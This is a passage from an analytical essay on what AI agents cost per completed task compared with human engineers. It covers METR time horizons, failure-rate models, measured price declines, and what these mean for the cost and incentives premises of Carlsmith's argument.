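The meaning of c in the cost equation therefore depends on who is paying. Suppose the $20 in the first example is the cost of serving an attempt, and the list price is $35. A customer pays ($35 + $10)/0.5, or $90, per completed task, with no separate charge for training. The developer keeps $15 from each attempt, or $30 per completed task, which it can put towards the training cost. This comes to $30 billion over a billion tasks, thirty times the training cost, but only $30 million over a million tasks, or 3 percent of the training cost.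 Someone who uses the list price for c and then adds F/N may count part of the training cost twice.

A shortage of chips can also raise the list price without changing the cost of serving, and Epoch AI thinks such a shortage is likely soon. A laboratory or state that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price, so it may be able to afford thousands of attempts that its customers couldn't. The Erdős attempts that cost over $220,000 at list prices might have cost OpenAI far less if it ran them on idle chips. If paying customers were waiting to use those chips, the attempts might have cost OpenAI close to the full amount in lost sales.

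## What AI agents cost per completed task compared with people

To compare an AI system's cost per completed task with a person's, we need to know how long the person would take. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps), has collected or estimated human times for more than 200 tasks, mostly in software. METR uses these times to describe each model by how long a task it can manage, measured by the time a person would need.

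### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They run a model on every task, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve of its success rate against the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the model's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent.

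A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures only how long the tasks take people, so the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80 percent success, which were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. A model that completes two-hour tasks half the time would complete only 20- to 30-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons confidently at 95 percent success.

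The horizon also doesn't measure cost. METR aims to measure the best a model can do, so it lets the model keep spending until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that point. The total cost can therefore be many times what was needed to reach that performance.

### Ord's hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, avoids this problem by using a chart METR published when it tested GPT-5. The chart shows the length of task a model completes half the time at each budget. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models rise and then flatten, because extra spending eventually stops helping.

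Ord added lines of constant hourly cost. Cost equals the hourly rate times the hours of human work, so each rate is a straight line with a slope of one on a chart with logarithmic axes, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, he found the cheapest line that touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the model's "sweet spot". Doubling the budget more than doubles the length of task the model can manage up to that point, and less than doubles it beyond.

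He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10 percent more lengthens the tasks an agent can complete by only 1 percent. He accepts that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where each curve visibly levels off.

Ord's rates are for attempts, half of which fail. The last column of the table doubles them to give the cost per completed task, assuming retries have the same chance of success and checking is free.

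| | Ord's rate per human-equivalent hour | Rate after paying for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 at best | $120 |
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, cheapest point | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4, where its curve levels off | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 |
| o3, cheapest point | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $700 |

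At their cheapest points, all these models cost less than an engineer, and some cost less than a hundredth as much. But their costs rise steeply near their limits. An attempt by GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, an increase of about 25-fold for a task less than three times as long.

The OpenAI figures are the least reliable. METR was still estimating the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from what o1 had cost, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. Costs that low could reverse the result for GPT-5. If its real price was a quarter of the estimate, a completed two-hour task cost $60 per hour of human work, half an engineer's rate. A later METR chart that measures spending in tokens instead of dollars supports his suspicion, because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

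Ord also notes that the chart covers only a few models, that some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only at the last moment, and that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate trend lines. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how cost changed near the limits of those systems but is a poor guide to what an agent costs in late 2026.

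### Longer tasks or more spending per hour

Ord found that models able to do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point, though the correlation was weak at the sweet spot. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, tasks of each new length would first become possible at an impractical price and become affordable only later.

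Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that spending can rise because the tasks are longer. Suppose an agent costs $10 on a one-hour task and its successor costs $80 on an eight-hour task. The cost of hiring an engineer for the same tasks also rises eightfold, from $120 to $960, so the agent still costs a twelfth as much. AI becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to the human cost of the same task.

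This is a good objection to treating a growing bill as a sign that progress is unsustainable. It has less force against Ord's hourly figures, which already divide cost by task length. Ord also grants that if costs and task lengths grow at the same rate, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. The disagreement is over whether they have done so.

Redwood Research suspects that the ratio of AI agents' costs to human costs mostly stayed constant during 2025. It expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to a person's over some range of task lengths, and better models to extend that range. It allows for exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used far more computing relative to human cost. But its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that the ratio stayed constant.

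The evidence is clearer within a single model. GPT-5's cost per attempt was about one ninth of the human cost on 45-minute tasks and equal to it on two-hour tasks. This ninefold rise in the ratio would be the same if all of GPT-5's prices were wrong by the same factor. Neither side has enough data on successive models. One could settle the question by measuring the longest task each new model can complete for a fixed share of the human cost, such as a tenth. If that length keeps growing, the progress doesn't depend on spending more per hour of human work.

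### Measurements from 2026

Newer models have made short programming tasks extremely cheap. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times per model. Their September results give the total cost of each model's 63 runs, and the other columns are calculated from that total.

| Model | Runs solved | Total cost | Cost per solved run | Engineer's time for the same money, at $120 an hour |
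|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 | 39 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 | 62 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 | 77 seconds |

An engineer would have to solve a task in under 39 seconds to be cheaper than Fable 5.1. Few real programming tasks are that short, so the model easily passes the labour benchmark on running costs alone. It probably still passes when the cost of checking its work is included. If an engineer spends five minutes reviewing each run, the cost per solved run rises from $1.29 to about $12, nearly all of it wages. The model is then cheaper only on tasks that would take the engineer more than about six minutes.

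The same results show why an agent's hourly cost is a poor measure of what its work costs. The median run took 5.4 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 9.7 minutes with Opus 5. Dividing the average cost of a run by these times gives very roughly $13 an hour for Fable 5.1 and $12 for Opus 5. Opus 5 is slightly cheaper by the hour, but it costs 60 percent more per solved run because it takes longer.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents the world's chips could support, using costs per agent-hour (one copy of an agent running for an hour). It concluded that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of leading models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open ones. To compare the cost of an agent-hour with a wage, we also need the agent's speed and success rate. For example, if an agent costs $20 an hour, takes one hour to attempt a task that takes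 a person five, and succeeds half the time, each completed task costs $40, or $8 per hour of human work.

Evidence from broader work is less favourable to AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, though some of the output may have been useful. A model that doesn't meet an employer's standard can't replace an employee at any price, so comparing its running cost with a salary would be misleading.

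According to The College Fix, a news site, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested agents on Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 professional tasks from 55 occupations. Every leading agent they tested, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier. The observed cost per completed task on that tier is therefore infinite, though a score of zero doesn't prove that success is impossible. An agent that failed 100 similar tasks could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 percent, in which case a success would cost about 33 times as much as an attempt.

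The ratio of AI cost to human cost per completed task thus ranges from a few percent or less on short, easily checked programming tasks to infinity on the hardest professional tasks, where agents completed none. A simple model of how agents fail helps explain why the ratio can rise so steeply.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord proposed the model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought also published. A long task consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them could end the attempt. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of human work in the task, success falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life. For a task of length t and a model with horizon h:

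probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 64 percent of the time on two-hour tasks and 41 percent on four-hour tasks.

To get the cost, let k be the AI's cost per hour of human work attempted, with w still the human's hourly wage. One attempt costs k × t. The owner needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average, so a completed task costs k × t × 2^(t/h). The person costs w × t. Dividing one by the other cancels the t outside the exponent:

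AI cost / human cost = (k/w) × 2^(t/h)

The two cost the same when 2^(t/h) = w/k, or:

t = h × log₂(w/k)

If w = $120 and k = $10, the AI costs a twelfth as much as a person per attempted hour, and their costs per completed task are equal when the task is log₂(12), or about 3.6, horizons long.

| Length of task | Success per attempt | Attempts needed on average | AI cost / human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
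| Half the horizon | 71% | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| The horizon | 50% | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 horizons | 25% | 4 | 0.33 |
| 3.6 horizons | 8% | 12 | 1 |
| 5 horizons | 3% | 32 | 2.7 |
| 10 horizons | 0.1% | 1,024 | 85 |

A model with a two-hour horizon breaks even with a person on tasks of about 7.2 hours. Halving the AI's price raises that length by one horizon, to 9.2 hours, while doubling the horizon at the same price raises it to 14.3 hours. Doubling the horizon helps more than halving the price whenever the AI costs less than half as much as the person per attempted hour.

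Both k and h must describe the model at the same level of spending. At METR's estimated prices, GPT-5 had a horizon of 45 minutes at $13 an hour and two hours at $120 an hour, so the low price can't be combined with the long horizon. For a two-hour task, an attempt at the higher rate would cost $240 and succeed half the time, for an average of $480 per completed task. An attempt at $13 an hour would cost $26 and succeed about 16 percent of the time, for an average of $165. This is less than the engineer's $240, but the buyer would have to check more than six attempts on average. If each check took ten minutes of an engineer's time, the total would be about $290.

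Under the model, even enormous budgets help little with very long tasks. With a two-hour horizon and k = $10, raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion per completed task extends the longest affordable task only from about 24 to about 42 hours of human work. If the model left nothing important out, an agent with a short horizon couldn't affordably complete a year-long research project under any of the three benchmarks, whoever was paying.

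The evidence for a constant failure rate is suggestive at best, as Ord wrote in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He offered the constant rate as a baseline for comparison and did not claim it was exact. A more recent experiment, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), measured success at different task lengths in over 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, constant-rate decay fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Their cost would stay close to k/w up to that length and then rise abruptly, which the formula wouldn't predict. The kind of task also affected the rate of decay almost as much as the model did, so one horizon can't describe a model's costs in every job.

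### When someone can check the work part-way

The formula depends on the assumptions that the owner discovers a failure only after paying for the whole attempt and that a failure destroys all the work done so far. People rarely manage long projects this way, and agents don't have to either.

Suppose a task takes an engineer 16 hours, and the agent has a two-hour horizon and costs $10 an hour. If nobody can check the work until the end, each attempt costs $160 and the agent needs 256 attempts. The completed task costs about $41,000, compared with $1,920 for the engineer.

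If a test stops the agent at the moment of its first mistake, failed attempts become shorter. The expected cost is then:

k × (h/ln 2) × (2^(t/h) − 1)

This comes to about $7,400, a saving of more than 80 percent. But the cost still grows exponentially with task length because the agent starts from the beginning each time.

Keeping the finished parts makes a much bigger difference. If the owner divides the task into n equal parts and can tell whether each is correct before starting the next, a failure costs only one part. The ratio to human cost becomes:

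(k/w) × 2^(t/(n × h))

If the task is split into eight two-hour parts, and each part takes two attempts at $20 per attempt, the whole task costs $320. Having an engineer spend 15 minutes ($30) checking each attempt would raise the total to $800, which is still less than half of what the engineer would charge to do the work.

| How the owner checks the 16-hour task | Cost per completed task, without checking costs |
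|---|---|
| Only at the end | $41,000 |
| Continuously, restarting after a mistake | $7,400 |
| After each of eight parts, keeping the finished ones | $320 |

This works only if the task divides into parts and a mistake is visible before later work depends on it. Software often meets both conditions, because programmers can write tests for each component. A business strategy, however, may look sound for months before its main assumption turns out to be wrong. Kwa and colleagues observed in 2025 that newer agents had become much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled without clear feedback. Agents may therefore be least reliable on the tasks that are hardest to check partway through.

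Checking also takes human time, which can become the main expense. Suppose checking an attempt takes a fifth as long as doing the task by hand, and the owner checks only at the end. With k = $10 and w = $120, the break-even length falls from 3.6 horizons to 1.8. Even if computing were free, it would rise only to 2.3 horizons, because the owner would still pay people to check failed attempts.

### If the failure rate falls during a task

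In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It adds one number, the shape κ:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, the model is the constant-rate model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has completed the early stages without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour. The estimates for AI models were all below 1, and Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6.

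The 80 percent horizons also suggest that the failure rate isn't constant. With a constant rate, a model's 50 percent horizon would be about three times as long as its 80 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured it as four to six times as long, which corresponds to a κ between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Replacing the old success probability in the cost ratio gives a new break-even length:

t = h × (log₂(w/k))^(1/κ)

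With κ = 0.6 and the same $120 and $10, the break-even task length rises from 3.6 horizons to about 8.4. For a task ten horizons long, the agent would need about 16 attempts instead of 1,024, and would cost about a third more than the person instead of 85 times as much.

On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the Weibull curve gives an expected success rate of 84 percent, down from 93 percent under a constant failure rate. A model with a two-hour horizon would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about six seconds, compared with about 104 seconds under a constant rate. Estimates at such high reliability are highly uncertain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but implies a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long.

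He also reports a κ of about 0.37 for the people in METR's data, who sometimes fail at long tasks too. Comparing the AI's cost per success with a person's wage, as if the person always succeeded, therefore somewhat understates the person's cost.

Using the Weibull curve to estimate costs has a more serious problem. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that failure rates fall during a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate is constant on every task, but its average success rate is 72 percent on one-hour tasks and 25 percent on ten-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 72 percent success rate at one hour would fall to under 4 percent at ten.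 The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on only because the tasks it hasn't yet failed are increasingly the easy ones.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If failures were mostly bad luck, the same agent would often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. The September Rails results have the same pattern. Fable 5.1 failed five of 63 runs, and three of those failures were on one task. If every run had the same chance of failure, the probability that the model would fail any one task three times would be about 1 percent.

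In Zhao's analysis of repeated runs, no model's failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the rate seemed to rise. That conclusion depends on assumptions the data can't test, such as that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. In METR's newer data, it also depends on whether the human times were measured or estimated. Zhao's point about mixed difficulty doesn't need these assumptions and is much more secure.

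Retries again cost more than the average success rate implies, because tasks vary in difficulty. At $10 an hour, an agent with a 25 percent success rate on ten-hour tasks would cost $400 per completed task if all tasks were equally hard. But each hard task needs 1,024 attempts on average, so a buyer who used the agent to finish every task would pay an average of about $51,000 per task, compared with $1,200 for an engineer.

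The buyer can avoid most of that expense by allowing the agent four attempts and then handing the task to an engineer. The agent then completes nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. The average cost, including the engineer's work, is about $930 per task. This saves the buyer about a fifth of the wage bill, even though the agent is too expensive to use for half of the work.

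## How long an expensive capability stays expensive

An agent that costs too much for half of a company's work this year may be cheap enough for all of it in three years. According to the capability premise, APS systems will become financially feasible by 2070. A system that is far too expensive when a laboratory first demonstrates it can therefore still make the premise true if its price falls enough by then.

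The relevant price is that of a fixed capability, which is the lowest price at a given date of reaching a set level of performance. This price can fall even as the best available performance becomes more expensive. Suppose the best system of 2030 solves 40 percent of a set of engineering problems at $1,000 per solution. In 2032, a new system solves 80 percent at $5,000 per solution, and a smaller one solves 40 percent at $10. The best performance then costs five times as much per solution as it did in 2030, but the price of solving 40 percent has fallen a hundredfold.

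Carlsmith sets the threshold for an APS system by the performance of the best humans, so it doesn't rise as AI improves. Once one system has passed that threshold, the cost clause depends on what it costs to reach the threshold, not on what far more capable systems cost. A government whose rival keeps buying better systems may feel forced to pay for the newest one each year, but that is a cost of keeping up with the rival and would arise even if APS systems had become cheap.

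### Does the burden last?

Ord argues that the recent shift towards inference creates a lasting cost. In his view, reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so a developer gets the benefit only by spending more every time the model runs.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that running costs can be high at first, but it doubts that they stay high. Ord's comparison of hourly costs includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show how the price of the same ability later changed.

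Developers can lower that price by training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, called distillation, which reduces the computing needed per token. They can also train models to reason more concisely, and newer chips do more calculations per dollar. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

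Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a piece of software that an AI system could first build for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Ord's argument holds for a buyer who always wants the newest capability and so repeatedly pays the high early price. The cost clause has a fixed threshold, so it concerns a buyer who needs one particular capability and can wait for its price to fall. Epoch AI's reply is therefore more relevant here than Ord's argument. But heavy spending on inference can still make the first APS system more expensive, and its price then has to fall further to reach the threshold.

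### Measurements of falling prices

The most detailed published method is that of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

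The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where further gains are harder to see. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. The main analysis excludes any model if an earlier one had a higher score and a lower price, since a buyer would have had little reason to choose it.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On a set of school contest mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs and is the closest of the three to the work of an agent, was a factor of 4.7 a year. That estimate is the least certain, because it rests on only 13 data points and its 90 percent interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half.

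Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen while inference gets cheaper. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the record score rises tenfold.

Their data also partly support Ord. When they held spending constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved at only about half the usual rate, so a large part of the progress on that test coincided with higher spending. But on the mathematics problems, holding spending constant slowed progress by only about 15 percent.

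Epoch AI has measured the fall in AI prices in two ways. The first compares the price per token of models with equal scores. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the decline at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The second measures the cost of a whole answer. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

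*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest estimated price decline. It combines 21,024 list prices with a single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, to calculate how the price per token changed across the whole market at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7 a year. In the central estimate, half of the fall came in two months of 2025 when cheap new models appeared, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

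Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would be the best series for the cost clause. An earlier version of the paper reported a result, but the November 2026 revision withdraws it. Zhu calculated the trend in three ways, over different periods. One gives a fall and two give a rise, and every margin of error includes no change. The main problem is that each model's token count per task comes from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

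| Series | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first series | A token, at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | An answer, at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | A token, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
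| Zhu | A completed task, at constant capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

### Why the series disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. A reasoning model may cost less per token than its predecessor but use many more tokens, so the price per token falls faster than the cost of an answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's first series. The price per token can also understate the decline. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell almost ninefold and the cost only threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled even though the same score became cheaper to achieve.

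The estimates also depend on which models are counted. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's main index covers every model on sale, including those that few buyers would choose on price. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their estimate of the price decline for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3 to 3.8 times a year. But this can't explain all of Zhu's lower figure, because even the cheapest models above two capability thresholds in Zhu's data became only 1.6 and 2.3 times cheaper per token each year.

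Prices also fall faster for new capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The price of an APS system might therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

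The most serious difficulty is that models with the same benchmark score may not be equally capable. Test questions can leak into training data, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A small model that matches an older, larger one on a test may therefore be worse at real work. Zhu found signs consistent with leaked questions in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 59 to 32 percent.

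A factor of about 3 a year is a more cautious figure than 10 or 13 for a forecast of several years. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it using only models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining decline comes mostly from better software and training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates of efficiency progress. It gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA Diamond figure of 3.2, which has a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and splits the rest equally among the other three. The paper attributes the much larger falls in list prices partly to hardware and pricing, and partly to developers spending more on training to save on each use.

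### From a price gap to a delay

Let G be the gap, the price at the first demonstration divided by the price a buyer can afford, and let r be the factor by which the price falls each year. After T years the price has fallen by a factor of r^T. It becomes affordable when r^T = G, so:

T = ln(G)/ln(r)

| Gap | Falling 1.7 times a year | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
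| 100 | 9 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 13.5 years | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 18 years | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 4 years |

The time needed to close a gap grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a thousandfold gap takes only three times as long to close as a tenfold one. A one-off price change has a limited effect for the same reason. If a seller doubled its price, a buyer would wait an extra ln(2)/ln(r) years, which is about five months when prices fall fivefold a year.

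The formula assumes a constant r, but in Roodman and Bye's figures the quarterly decline slows from 66 to 32 percent. If it slows steadily over two years and then stays at 32 percent, a tenfold gap closes in about seven months and a thousandfold gap in a little under three years.

### What could slow the fall

A shortage of chips can keep prices up even while models become more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use grew more than 25-fold in a year as tokens became cheaper. If a new method cuts the computing per task to a fifth but customers then want ten times as many tasks, they will need twice as many chips. If there aren't enough chips, customers will bid up the price.

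A power shortage would affect prices mainly by limiting how many chips can run, because operating costs, including electricity, are only about a tenth of the yearly cost of a large data centre. Prices would keep falling even if hardware progress stopped completely. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score from downloadable models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year with better chips and would have fallen by a factor of 3.2 without them. At the slower rate, a thousandfold price gap would close in 5.9 years instead of 4.5. This estimate doesn't cover a shortage so severe that chips become more expensive each year.

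At each step, an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier work, which adds little to the cost of tests with short questions but much more to the cost of long tasks. The seller stores this material in processed form, known as cached input, and charges less for it than for new text. In the coding runs examined in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90 to 94 percent of the tokens and 27 to 38 percent of the spending. If every other price fell tenfold while the price of cached input stayed the same, the cost of runs with the 38 percent share would fall only 2.3-fold.

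Gundlach and colleagues left cached input out of their GPQA Diamond costs because it was negligible for that benchmark, and they didn't study the newer benchmarks for agents and long documents. Their estimate that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year may therefore be too fast for long projects. However, the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold in the same year, so newer chips seem to be improving at running agents in particular.

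Price cuts that come from shrinking profit margins can't continue indefinitely. For the mathematics problems, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models but by a factor of 4.7 for downloadable ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences to competition. A developer that charges five times what a task costs to serve can cut its price at most fivefold before it starts to lose money. Some prices may already be too low to last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the measured fall may be a subsidy to users. If that money ran out, prices might jump once and then resume their fall from a higher level.

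A capability's price may also have a floor. Epoch AI thinks a model probably needs a minimum number of parameters to be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Human checking sets another limit, since wages don't fall with the price of computing. Suppose running a system costs $50,000 per completed task and the buyer can afford $500. If the running cost falls tenfold each year, it reaches $500 in two years. If checking each completed task also takes $400 of human labour, the running cost must fall to $100, which takes 2.7 years. If checking costs $600, cheaper computing will never make the task affordable.

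Very long tasks can stay expensive for longer. Under Ord's constant failure rate, cheaper inference barely lengthens the tasks an agent can do affordably, as *Agent economics* also concludes. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon needs about a million attempts on average to complete a 40-hour task. If each attempted hour costs one twelfth of an engineer's hourly wage, a success costs about 87,000 times as much as the engineer. If costs fall tenfold a year, that gap takes almost five years to close. But a better model with a four-hour horizon and the same hourly cost would immediately cut the gap to about 85 times, which would take less than two years to close. These numbers are only illustrative, but a forecaster who considers only price may greatly overestimate the delay when agents are also becoming more reliable.

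### Next year and 2070

A short forecast depends heavily on how fast the price falls each year. Suppose an APS system existed today and cost eight times what a buyer could afford. The buyer could afford it within a year if its price fell tenfold a year, but not if it fell fivefold, and at Zhu's rate the buyer would have to wait four years. Each of these rates is consistent with some published measurement. A forecast of what will be affordable next year should therefore use the recent price history of the specific kind of work, including the cost of failed attempts and checking, rather than an average across benchmarks.

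For 2070, the date of the first demonstration matters much more. The probability that the system is affordable by then is the probability that someone demonstrates it by 2070 − T. Suppose a forecaster is 65 percent confident of a demonstration by 2070, with one percentage point on each of the last ten years. A thousandfold gap that shrinks by a factor of three each year takes 6.3 years to close, so the probability of affordability by 2070 is about 59 percent. At the same rate, even the ten-thousandfold gap between Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures of $250,000 and $25 an hour would close in time if the demonstration came in 2061. At Zhu's rate, the demonstration would have to come by about 2052.

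These calculations require the price to fall only by the size of the gap, not to keep falling until 2070. A threefold fall every year from 2026 to 2070 would make AI about 10^21 times cheaper, which nobody should assume. If someone demonstrates a system in the 2040s, its price would have decades to fall far enough. Someone who accepts an early demonstration but denies that the system will be affordable by 2070 must therefore argue that its price will stop falling before the gap closes, or will fall far more slowly than most of these measurements suggest.

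## How the chosen meaning changes the rest of the argument

Cost affects at least two premises of Carlsmith's argument. The capability premise is true only if APS systems are affordable, and the incentives premise is true only if people have strong reasons to build them, which also depends on the price. If a reader interprets "financially feasible" strictly, less therefore remains to be shown for the incentives premise.

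Anyone who accepts the capability premise under the value benchmark has also accepted much of the incentives premise, because expecting a system to be worth more than it costs is a reason to build it. Accepting the capability premise under the budget benchmark doesn't provide that reason, so the price matters again in the incentives premise.

The $50 billion system described earlier would earn back only $20 billion. Under the budget benchmark, it satisfies the capability premise, but the incentives premise may fail because investors have no reason to fund the system. Under the value benchmark, with value measured by earnings, the capability premise fails, so the argument breaks down before it reaches the incentives premise.

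If a government thought the system's military use was worth $100 billion, the system would pass the value benchmark after all. The more kinds of value a reader counts, the closer "affordable" comes to meaning "somebody has a strong reason to pay for it". If the reader counts everything a payer might care about, including prestige and fear of a rival, the incentives premise adds little beyond a comparison with other ways of getting the same result.

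### Flammable tables

Carlsmith's doubts about incentives are mostly about alternatives to systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. He assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate the powerful tasks in his definition, but they might do it with systems that lack one or both of these abilities. Translating languages and classifying proteins, for example, don't seem to require either. Specialised systems may also need less of both, and some builders may avoid planning systems because of the risk.

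He uses "incentives" broadly, as his example of tables shows. If people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material for them, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Suppose a flammable table costs $50 to make and sells for $100, while a fire-resistant one costs $80 and sells for $110. The maker earns $50 on the flammable table and $30 on the other, so it produces flammable tables even though customers prefer fire-resistant ones.

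In this analogy, the table is automated work, and its flammability is agentic planning and strategic awareness. A company that wants software to manage its suppliers may not care whether the software has these properties. But many useful tasks have little training data, and Carlsmith suggests that the most efficient way to automate them might be to train general planning agents with a broad picture of the world and then adapt them to each task. The company would then have an incentive, in his sense, to use an APS system, even though it never specifically wanted one.

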